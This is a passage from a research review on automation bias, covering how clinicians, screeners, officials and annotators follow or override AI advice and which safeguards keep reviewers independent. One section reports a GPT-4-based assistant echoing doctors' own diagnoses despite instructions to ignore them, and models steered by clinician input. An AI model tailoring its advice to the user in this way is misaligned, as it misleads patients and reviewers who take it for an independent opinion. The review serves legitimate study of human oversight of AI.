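When the radiologist and the AI agree, the mistakes partly cancel out. When they disagree, both mistakes keep the radiologist's answer away from the AI's, and these are the cases in which advice could have changed the outcome. In practice, the errors would usually be smaller than in this example, because radiologists notice some things an AI misses and so the overlap is only partial.

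Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, hospitals should give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person assisted by the AI. No person would then check the cases given to the AI, so hospitals would need to know in advance which cases those should be.

The same gap appears with language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with a model and some with only conventional resources. A later review, *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, gives median scores of 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors who had the model therefore missed most of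 the possible gain, though some may have asked it poor questions rather than rejected good answers.

Doctors can underweight good advice and still be misled by bad advice, as they were in the experiments with planted errors. A doctor who moves halfway towards every suggestion gets half the benefit of the correct ones and half the harm of the wrong ones. Even the mammography readers, the standard example of over-reliance, gave a wrong grade about 20 per cent of the time when the suggested grade was correct. Readers who copied every suggestion in the main set would have scored 70 per cent, but the inexperienced readers' figures imply that they scored about 62 per cent overall.

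### Warnings that doctors click away

Hospital software interrupts doctors when a prescription may conflict with another drug, an allergy or a test result. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review from December 2025, cites an earlier study in which doctors overrode a median of 87 per cent of drug-interaction alerts, with a range of 49 to 96 per cent across health systems.

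Recent figures for single systems vary just as widely. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports nearly 124,000 alerts at one hospital. Reminders, the lowest level, made up 42 per cent of the alerts and stopped only 1 per cent of the prescriptions they flagged. Warnings stopped 54 per cent and mandatory alerts 97 per cent. The hospital reserved these higher levels for more serious problems, which must explain some of the difference.

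A high override rate doesn't show that doctors are careless. The December 2025 review describes a hospital where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92 per cent of them clinically insignificant. Suppose a doctor there overrode 87 of every 100 alerts. If the 13 alerts the doctor followed included all 8 that mattered, no patient would be worse off. A doctor who chose the 13 at random would have the same override rate but would override about 7 of the 8 important alerts.

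The reasons for an override can help distinguish the two. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes might slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 37 per cent of them between 2020 and 2024. They overrode 60 per cent where the patient had taken such painkillers before, and the totals imply only about 4 per cent of the rest. Many doctors probably reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug could take it again, though they may also have renewed old prescriptions out of habit.

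*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined 1,243 alerts recommending treatment for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 60 per cent of them. In nearly nine out of ten overrides, they gave as their reason that they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. Those can be sensible responses to a single high reading, but doctors selected them from a list, and selecting one doesn't prove that the doctor did it.

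Clinicians are right to ignore some alerts. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that most warnings in one system were correct as general statements about drugs, but many weren't relevant to the particular patient. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* gives the example of a reminder for hospital doctors to verify a patient's home medications, which also appears when an outpatient doctor opens the record. But according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, false alarms can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and overlook warnings that could prevent harm.

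### Child-welfare screeners and a miscalculated score

When someone reports suspected child abuse to a hotline, a call worker decides whether the agency should look into it. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues studied an agency whose workers saw a risk score while making this decision. The score was sometimes wrong because the software miscalculated inputs about the family's previous contact with child welfare services. The errors were accidental, so the researchers could see how people respond to a faulty tool in their ordinary work.

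The workers' decisions changed when the agency introduced the tool, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow the tool's score when it misestimated the risk, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* attributes this partly to the workers' access to the correct history in the agency's own data systems.

The result may not mean that the workers noticed the errors. Suppose a worker never looks at the score and judges each call from the file. Correct scores are based on much the same facts as the file, so the worker's decisions might match 75 per cent of them but only 50 per cent of the miscalculated ones. Agreement would then fall without the worker noticing any errors. The tool did change decisions overall, so most workers probably gave the score some weight alongside the file. It makes little difference to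 the children concerned whether a worker spotted the mistake or gave more weight to better information.

Reviewers could also have followed many wrong scores, even though they followed them less often than correct ones. The finding shows that human review caught some of the tool's mistakes, but not that it caught most of them.

### Officials, stereotypes and biased advice

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, members of the public received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. They followed the algorithm no more than the expert.

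Alon-Barkat and Busuioc interpret this as evidence that there was no automation bias. But the comparison only tests whether people defer more to machines than to experts, and people could follow both even when the evidence contradicts the advice.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This selective adherence was about as strong for the expert's advice as for the algorithm's. An algorithm that was equally accurate for every group could still lead to discrimination if its users acted on its warnings mainly for one group.

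The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants also differ from the public in training and experience, and the experiment had no group of officials from before the scandal for comparison. The participants may also have guessed what a survey about algorithms and ethnicity was testing.

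The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people overseeing an AI catch discriminatory advice (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). In the study, 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a discriminatory AI. The participants worked in banks and personnel departments, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence about public officials.

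Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference abstract that participants followed the AI's advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. The advice did affect their decisions, although the rate of agreement alone doesn't show this. EU Policy Lab (2025), the unit behind the study, reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias but didn't eliminate it.

The equal rates count against relying on human oversight to prevent discrimination. A reviewer who sees one application at a time may have no way to tell that a recommendation is biased, because rejecting a woman can look reasonable until someone compares her with similar men. The child-welfare workers could find the missing history in a single family's file, but discrimination usually appears in the pattern across many files, which an individual reviewer never sees.

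### Why people follow some tools and ignore others

These settings differ in many ways, so comparing them can suggest explanations but can't separate their effects. Access to other evidence probably matters most. The child-welfare workers had the correct history, and doctors could see that a patient had already taken a painkiller. An inexperienced radiologist has the image but can't reliably read it, and so has little evidence to weigh against a confident suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify independently. People are therefore most likely to follow wrong advice in the difficult cases where they have the most reason to ask for it.

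Doctors dismiss alerts partly because they can see how often the alerts are wrong. A doctor who receives 48 alerts per admission quickly learns that most are false alarms, because many are obviously irrelevant as soon as they appear. But a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may not learn of the error for months, or ever if the patient goes elsewhere. The mammography readers began with ten correct suggestions, so they learned to trust the tool. People are therefore more likely to ignore a tool when its errors are frequent and visible, and to trust it when they are rare or hidden.

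This feedback can mislead in both directions. Overriding even a valid interaction alert usually does no harm, because most patients exposed to a risk aren't injured. If 2 per cent of patients who receive a dangerous combination are harmed, a doctor could override 30 valid warnings in a row with a better than even chance that no patient is harmed.

Time pressure can lead people to follow advice or to ignore it, probably depending on which takes less effort. It is usually easier to dismiss an alert with a click, but easier to accept a suggested diagnosis or a drafted order, as with the judge who went straight to the score when he was in a hurry. The protocol for the 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Trust or Verify?*, lists increasing cognitive demands as a possible influence on decisions, but both groups had the same time limit. Participants had an average of 12 and a half minutes per case and still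 accepted planted errors, so people can follow wrong advice without being severely short of time. Cusacovich and colleagues found no significant sign that recent workload changed the assistant's effect.

The evidence about blame is the weakest. Dratsch told RSNA, the radiologists' society, that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias. The Dutch civil servants' behavior is consistent with this, if they learned from the scandal that officials can't avoid responsibility by blaming an algorithm. But accountability could also increase deference if following the tool shields reviewers from blame, as it may have for judges in Kentucky. A screener who rejects a high score may have to explain that decision if a child is later hurt. An experiment could test this by telling some reviewers that they will have to justify every decision and others that they will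 have to justify only their overrides, then comparing how many planted errors each group accepts.

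## Which safeguards keep a reviewer's judgment separate from the advice?

Most safeguards that researchers have tested change how often reviewers follow advice, but it is less clear that they help reviewers spot bad advice. Asking veterinary specialists to decide before seeing an AI's answer made them less likely to accept both its mistakes and its correct answers. In a larger experiment, deciding first brought laypeople's final estimates closer to the tool's. Written explanations can increase over-reliance. The public sees a decision as fairer when a human reviews the algorithm's advice, even if the review is minimal.

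### Deciding before seeing the advice

A reviewer who sees the tool's answer first may adjust it slightly without working out an answer from the evidence. A court or hospital can prevent this by hiding the advice until the reviewer has recorded an answer. Doing so adds a step to every case, and reviewers may become attached to their first answer and learn less from good advice.

In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) tested whether people anchor less on a risk score if they make their own prediction before seeing it. They recruited 531 people online to predict whether offenders sentenced in Pennsylvania would be rearrested within three years. For 25 of the offenders, 260 participants saw the score alongside a short description. The other 271 first estimated the chance of rearrest as a percentage and made a yes-or-no prediction,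 then saw the score and could revise both.

People who saw the score at the start ended up further from it, which is the opposite of what anchoring would produce.

| Estimate of the risk of rearrest | Average distance from the score |
|---|---|
| First answer, before seeing the score | 18.8 points |
| Only answer, with the score shown alongside the description | 16.1 points |
| Revised answer, after seeing the score second | 13.3 points |

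The distance between people's answers and the tool's score was about 14 per cent smaller than in the unaided first answers for people who saw the score at the start, and 29 per cent smaller for people who saw it after answering once on their own. Yes-or-no predictions matched the tool equally often in both groups, and each group was between 57 and 58 per cent accurate.

Presenting the score as a separate step probably drew attention to it. Participants spent a median of 10 seconds on each assessment, so some who saw the score with the description may have hardly looked at it. A judge who has spent half an hour on a file might react differently. Answering twice also took longer, about 15 minutes for the whole set of offenders compared with 11.

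Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of wrong advice in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In the first of two experiments, 150 laypeople in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and judged their guilt. A fictitious AI gave an assessment of each case, which fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. About half the participants saw the assessment before judging, and the rest saw it afterwards. Across the two experiments, wrong assessments made people less accurate, particularly when they saw the assessment before judging.

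The two results are compatible. Most of the statements in the Spanish experiment clearly pointed to one verdict, so people who judged first had good reason to keep their answer. The participants who saw the Pennsylvania score had only a few facts about each offender, enough for little more than a guess. The score was right more often than they were, so it made sense for them to move towards it. Deciding first may therefore protect reviewers mainly when the evidence is good enough for them to reach a sound answer alone.

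Results on laypeople also don't always replicate. Agudo and colleagues cite another experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted most accurately when they answered before seeing the score, but Fogliato and colleagues found no difference in accuracy. Fogliato's team also failed to reproduce Green and Chen's finding that a score pointing to higher risk influences people more when the defendant is black.

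### Specialists who kept their first answer

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI's answers together with the image, and eight saw them only after recording their own diagnoses. The AI gave a confidence percentage for each finding, with a red triangle if the percentage was 60 or more.

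The triangle makes it possible to separate the effect of framing from that of information. Findings at 59 and 61 per cent are backed by nearly the same evidence, so a jump in diagnoses at 60 per cent must come mostly from the triangle. Albright compared Kentucky defendants on either side of a cut-off for a similar reason. The estimated jump was 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the AI's answers at the start and 11 points for those who diagnosed first, so diagnosing first reduced the triangle's influence but didn't remove it.

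It also made radiologists less likely to follow correct advice from the AI. The accuracy figures in the table cover only the findings on which experts were most likely to agree, because the correct answer for the others is often unclear.

| | AI shown with the image | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all AI-flagged findings that the radiologist reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
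| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

On these figures, diagnosing first costs 2 points of accuracy when the AI is right and gains 4 points when it is wrong. If the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, diagnosing first gives better results overall when

$$4e > 2(1-e), \quad \text{that is, when } e > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Few hospitals would buy an AI that was wrong a third of the time, so making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice would usually lower accuracy slightly. Doing so could still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a correct one. But with 19 participants, differences of 2 and 4 points could easily be due to chance.

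The radiologists who diagnosed first changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, and about 5 per cent of those that conflicted with the AI. Some of their independence may therefore have been reluctance to reopen a finished case. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion. The average review took just over three minutes in both groups, but times varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference.

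Radiologists also seem to judge more independently of the AI when a finding is critical. For findings that weren't urgent, radiologists who saw the AI's output at the start reported 76 per cent of what it flagged, compared with 65 per cent for those who made their own diagnosis first. For critical findings, the shares were 67 and 65 per cent. Fogliato and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

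### Doctors who saw a language model first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared showing doctors an assistant's analysis before they answered with showing it afterwards. The 70 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The assistant, based on GPT-4, analysed each case and compared its answers with the doctor's. The 27 doctors who saw its analysis first averaged 85 per cent. The 43 who answered first averaged 75 per cent before consulting it and 82 per cent afterwards.

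The 3-point difference between the final scores could be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the assistant's advice first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) than those who decided first. The assistant scored almost 90 per cent by itself, so doctors had more to gain from following it than from staying independent. The trial included no planted errors, so it can't show whether deciding first would have protected doctors from bad advice.

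Unlike the radiologists, these doctors readily revised their answers. After consulting the assistant, those who had answered first scored higher on the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lower in 12. This may be because the assistant criticised each of the doctor's diagnoses and the doctor had to choose whether to keep or change the original answer, whereas the radiologists could move on to the next image.

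A smaller study, *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), found strong agreement with the AI among five specialists who made a diagnosis before using it. Agreement was lower and more varied among six doctors who used the AI throughout, but three of them were still in training, so the gap could be due to experience as easily as to when they used the AI.

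### When the tool sees the reviewer's answer

Letting the reviewer decide first can make the tool less independent, because a language model may adapt its advice to what the reviewer has written. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases from their trial. The assistant had been told to disregard the doctor's input, but when the doctor answered first, its supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent when the assistant went first.

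*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examined simulated consultations with eight models, some in several versions, and found that a doctor's stated reasoning can change a model's later advice for better or worse.

This weakens the protection that a second opinion should provide. If a doctor suspects pneumonia and the assistant agrees partly because the doctor mentioned it, the doctor seems to have two opinions but has little more than one. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists already treat an AI's prediction as more independent of their own reading than it is, and an assistant that echoes its user would make that mistake more harmful.

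The software can generate the advice from the case file alone and keep it hidden until the doctor has answered. It can then criticise the doctor's reasoning in a separate step.

### A recorded first answer as a measurement

Recording a reviewer's first answer also lets researchers measure the advice's influence, because the weight of advice and the switch fraction both require that starting point. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that some researchers skip these measures and only compare people's accuracy with and without AI. Such comparisons can't show whether people rejected good advice, accepted bad advice or did both.

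In the recidivism experiment, people who answered before seeing the tool's advice had an average weight of advice of 0.37 for their percentage estimates. They changed 10.2 per cent of their yes-or-no predictions, but agreement with the tool rose only from 61.7 to 65.4 per cent. Since each change either matched the tool's prediction or departed from it, about 7 in 100 predictions switched to match the tool and 3 switched away from it. A court that looked only at the agreement rate would have noticed little more than a third of the changes.

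People may have moved away from the tool's advice because they saw its percentage but not its yes-or-no prediction, and their own percentages and predictions didn't always match. They predicted a rearrest for about a quarter of the offenders whose risk they put below 50 per cent.

But asking for a first answer can change the influence it is meant to measure. In the same experiment, the score appeared to influence people about twice as strongly when they answered first. A court that added this step for one month to measure a tool's influence could therefore overestimate its usual influence, or might underestimate it if the reviewers are cautious specialists. Judges may also enter a careless first answer to get past the screen, or stick to their first answer to avoid a record of having changed their minds. Randomly withholding the advice in some cases, as in Dane County, avoids these problems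 but introduces other distortions.

### Making reviewers stop and think

Cognitive forcing functions are devices that interrupt a quick, automatic response. Checklists in aviation and medicine are early examples. Advisory tools can use them by requiring reviewers to answer before they see the advice, showing advice only on request, or delaying it.

An experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested such safeguards on decisions about food. As Agudo and colleagues describe it, participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish and choose a similar dish with less. When the AI was wrong, people who had answered before seeing its advice did better and followed it less than people who saw the advice first. Both groups still showed some automation bias.

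*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) summarises earlier research in which asking people to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong reduced over-reliance more than standard explanations did. People often found the most effective interventions frustrating or cumbersome.

That frustration matters because reviewers handle many cases. If doctors had to reflect for 20 seconds on each of the 48 alerts per admission in the hospital described earlier, they would spend 16 minutes on alerts for every patient, nearly all of it on warnings that don't matter. They would probably learn to click through the prompt as well. A hospital could reserve the pause for dangerous prescriptions, but it would then need a way to identify the important alerts.

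Rules that require a reason or a supervisor's approval only for an override, like those for Kentucky's judges and the child-welfare workers, make it easier to follow the advice than to reject it. A court that wants independent decisions could ask for a short reason either way, so that agreeing takes as much effort as disagreeing. This would remove one incentive to follow the advice, but judges who agree with the tool could still copy its reasons.

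### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that encourage people to consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the AI system and its reliability. Explanations are mostly meant to do the second. In principle, a doctor who reads that an AI flagged a possible fracture because of a dark line can look at the line and see that it is only a shadow.

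Explaining the advice helps keep a reviewer's judgment separate only if the reviewer can check the explanation, and does. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people made decisions about tutoring with an AI's help, and the researchers varied whether the AI highlighted relevant passages and whether it gave written reasons. Written reasons significantly increased over-reliance (p = 0.004), whereas highlighting had no notable effect. This is probably because written reasons give people an argument for the AI's answer, while people still have to interpret highlighted passages themselves.

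The study measured over-reliance as the share of questions people got wrong when the AI was wrong, which includes mistakes they would have made anyway. A control group that saw no suggestions made significantly fewer errors on the same questions, so the AI's advice caused some of the mistakes in the group that saw it.

Giving reasons for wrong advice doesn't always make it more persuasive. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study seemed to resist wrong advice better when it came with step-by-step reasoning than when it came as a ranked list. *First Impressions* (2026) cites work on diabetes prediction in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. That suggests explanations help more when people have to do something with them, though it can't show whether reflection alone would have worked as well.

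*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested natural-language explanations and other ways of presenting an AI's advice. The format changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they told correct advice from wrong advice. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5 per cent of trials, rejecting correct advice in 20.8 per cent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 per cent, so overrides introduced errors more than twice as often as they fixed them.

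That ratio looks worse than it is, because people have more opportunities for a mistaken override when most of the advice is correct. If the AI was right in 75 per cent of trials, participants would have rejected 28 per cent of the correct advice (20.8/75) and 39 per cent of the wrong advice (9.7/25). They would have had some ability to tell the two apart, but not enough for their overrides to improve the results overall. If the AI was right in only 68 per cent of trials, the same figures would mean they had no such ability.

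### General warnings and warnings about a particular case

A general warning that a tool makes mistakes doesn't help reviewers identify them, so it can make reviewers more independent but less accurate. Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a reviewer who can't tell which answers are wrong reverses 10 of the 100 answers at random. On average, the reviewer keeps 72 correct answers and corrects 2 wrong ones, for a total of 74. If a general warning leads the reviewer to reverse 20 answers instead, the average total falls to 68, with 64 correct answers kept and 4 wrong ones corrected.

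A general warning about mistakes in the advice helps only if it prompts the reviewer to look for them and the reviewer can find them. A warning about a particular case can help more because it shows the reviewer where to look.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* combined both kinds. In this 2026 trial, doctors learned how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and each recommendation came with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. Ratings from three language models of different families determined the colour. The cues raised doctors' scores by 7.6 points, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be small or substantial.

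Since the same doctors received both cues, the trial can't show which one worked. The traffic light seems more likely, because it could mark the three cases in which the researchers had planted errors. But the light is also advice from an AI. If the rating models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light will turn green beside a wrong diagnosis and probably make the doctor more confident in it. Other models may also catch planted errors more easily than the mistakes that language models share. The trial is therefore better evidence that a second automated check can improve decisions than that it makes doctors independent of AI.

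Even a warning based on sound information can have a pull of its own, as the red triangle did in the veterinary experiment.

### A legal duty to have a human review the advice

Laws and policy recommendations often stress people's right not to be subject to a fully automated decision, and they treat human review as protection against algorithmic errors. The right means little if the reviewer confirms whatever the tool advises. The protection depends on how strongly the tool influences the final decision, which can't be determined from the reviewer's signature.

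Agudo and colleagues give the example of RisCanvi, a system that assesses prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. Officials see its assessment first, then press one button to confirm it or another to change it. According to research they cite, officials disagree with the system 3.2 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of the prisoners it classes as high risk go on to reoffend.

These figures don't prove that officials defer too much. If only 5 per cent of the other prisoners reoffend, the high-risk group is more than three times as likely to do so, so the rating is useful. Officials might also have reached most of the same ratings alone. But nobody can check this from the records, because officials never give their own rating before they see the system's.

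Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* objects more broadly that a legal duty to oversee an algorithm assumes abilities people mostly lack, such as the ability to find its errors. The findings that bail judges did worse than an algorithm and that bank and personnel staff didn't resist discriminatory advice support this objection.

A reviewer's ability to judge independently depends partly on working conditions, which a law can also regulate. The child-welfare workers, for example, could compare a miscalculated score with the family's correct history. Agudo and colleagues write that a reviewer needs skills, experience, motivation, time and the ability to disagree with the system, among other things. A more useful legal duty would therefore require that reviewers have independent access to the evidence, have enough time to read it, and are regularly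 tested with planted errors.

Training alone probably isn't enough, since the doctors in Pakistan accepted planted errors even after a course on evaluating AI output.

This reply doesn't cover discrimination that is visible only across many files. Better conditions for individual reviewers can't replace an audit that compares those files. Planted errors also take up reviewers' time, and an agency must make sure none of them affects a real person.

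### Reassurance without scrutiny

People regard decisions by machines as less fair than decisions by human judges. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested whether human review changes this. Across two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but kept the final say.

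NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a seminar announcement, describes research in which experimenters varied whether a judge's review was thorough or brief, both with and without an algorithm. Adding a human judge to the AI eliminated the overall gap in perceived fairness between AI and human judges, even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* that people viewed decisions by a human and an AI together much like human decisions.

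Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate. If a one-minute review reassures the public as much as a half-hour one, a court under pressure to save money has little reason to pay for the longer review. But participants evaluated cases described to them, and a defendant in jail might care much more than they did about whether the judge had read the file.

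Public confidence is a poor guide to whether reviewers are independent. Better evidence would be a court's published figures on how many errors planted in the advice its reviewers catch and how much correct advice they reject. Both figures are needed because a reviewer who rejected all advice would catch every planted error.

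## Do people who check AI outputs stay independent of AI help?

People who see a model's suggestions while labeling text adopt most of them, so the model looks much more accurate when researchers grade it against those labels. Checkers seem to stay more independent when they see evidence without a verdict, but in the main experiment on this, the benefit disappeared as they gained practice.

People who check AI outputs include annotators who sort text into categories, raters who decide whether a chatbot's answer is true, and programmers who approve commands or changes to a program. AI systems produce more than people can check unaided, so checkers often get help from another model, such as a suggested label, a critique or a summary.

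When a biased checker approves a wrong answer, the error can harm people who rely on that answer. Developers may also use the checker's verdict to train or grade new models, which can spread the error. For example, if a model labels every joke about religion as hateful and annotators agree, the next model trained on their labels learns the same rule, and its answers score as correct on a test built from those labels.

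### Labels that a model suggested

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked online workers to label 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination, using 20 labels such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

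When workers had no help, the majority chose only 40 per cent of the labels GPT-4 had produced. This rose to 81 to 87 per cent among workers who saw GPT-4's labels, depending on how the screen presented them. The increase therefore shows that seeing the labels influenced workers' choices, and not only that workers agreed with GPT-4.

The voting rule probably accounts for part of the jump, because majority voting can magnify an influence that all the workers share, even though it reduces errors that differ from person to person. If each worker independently chooses a label with probability 0.45, at least three out of five choose it about 41 per cent of the time. If the probability rises to 0.70, they do so about 84 per cent of the time, so a 25-point shift in individual choices would become a 43-point shift in majority decisions.

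The suggestions also changed how good the models appeared to be. Schroeder and colleagues graded each model with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are in the answer key) with recall (the share of the answer key's labels that the model found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

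GPT-4 scored 0.47 and Llama 0.44 against the labels of unaided people, but each scored 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. The models' answers were the same in both comparisons, so the difference in scores came from the labels.

Some of the shift may have been an improvement, because people overlook things. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), an annotation project that shows a model's answers only after annotators have given their own, reports that the model identified clues the annotators had missed, such as an Italian speaker's remark that something didn't look vegetarian. But Schroeder's task was subjective and had no independent answer key to show which added labels were right. The additions could still change a study's conclusions. Unaided workers applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text applied it to 19.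 A health department reading the second set would think data mattered far more to people's vaccination decisions.

AI suggestions influence experts too. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a model averaged 43.9 per cent when they worked alone and 71.5 per cent when they saw its suggestions.

Suggestions don't reliably save time. Schroeder's unaided workers took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt, while those with suggestions took 66 to 91 seconds, though they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. *AnnoABSA* (2026) tested a tool for labelling opinions in text. Suggestions cut the average time from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds (30 per cent), but the test had only eight annotators. Time savings are also hard to interpret, since they can come from less typing or less thought.

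The workers with suggestions felt they understood the task better and were more confident in their answers, but they did no better or worse on questions that checked their understanding.

### Errors that people could have caught

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and knew which were wrong. Each person checked ten figures, and the results cover the last seven, four of which were wrong.

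Participants judged 66 to 68 per cent of the figures correctly. Someone who rejected every figure without reading the table would have scored 57 per cent (four out of seven), so their checking improved on that by only 9 to 11 percentage points. They caught 82 per cent of spelling mistakes, such as a confused digit, and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of the errors that required applying the reporting rules. Like the doctors and child-welfare workers, participants corrected the advice mainly where they could easily verify it.

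Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures than the other half, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 2 percentage points higher in a simple comparison and no different after statistical adjustment. Whether the extra step does harm therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious its errors are. Judges have a similar incentive to accept a recommendation when they must give a reason only for overriding it.

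Two results count against common assumptions. Beck and colleagues made the first three figures all correct for some participants and all incorrect for others, but this had no detectable effect on how participants treated later figures. If early successes taught the mammography readers to trust their system, three examples may be too few to have that effect. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants also made no difference, possibly because it was only 75 pence.

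People with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate. That isn't necessarily a reason for companies to hire sceptics, because more than half of the figures were wrong, so suspicion helped, and sceptics also rejected more correct figures. With an AI that was right 95 per cent of the time, rejecting correct figures could easily lower accuracy more than catching errors raised it. The researchers also measured attitudes for fewer than half of the participants. And because everyone worked with suggestions, we can't tell how many of the missed errors were due to the AI.

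### Evidence without a verdict

A checker can get an AI's help finding the relevant facts without seeing what the AI concluded from them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with sentences from answers by Gemini, the company's chatbot. Raters recruited online judged whether each sentence was accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed.

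Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time, individual people 75.1 per cent and majorities of people 80.6 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, it was right only about 60 per cent of the time, and majorities about 71 per cent. Jain and colleagues therefore used the majority verdict for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

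They then varied what help people received on the difficult sentences.

| What the raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Lower than without help (p < 0.001) |

Reasoning and verdicts helped most when the AI was right but did the most harm when it was wrong, so they produced no significant gain overall. The quotations also helped when the AI was right, and they did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Overall accuracy with the quotations was 73.3 per cent (p = 0.023). Jain and colleagues report 69.3 per cent accuracy without help, but their separate figures for right and wrong verdicts imply about 67 per cent, so the gain was probably between 4 and 6 points.

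Raters made more errors when they saw a verdict together with reasoning or a confidence level, but a verdict alone didn't significantly increase errors. This fits the earlier finding that written reasons can make wrong advice more convincing. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the same danger for raters who see a model's critiques, since a persuasive explanation might lead them always to defer.

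Jain and colleagues also showed some raters two AI analyses that argued for opposite verdicts. These raters didn't over-rely on either one, but they were no more accurate than people without help. They had about twice as much text to read as any other group, so they may have ignored the analyses.

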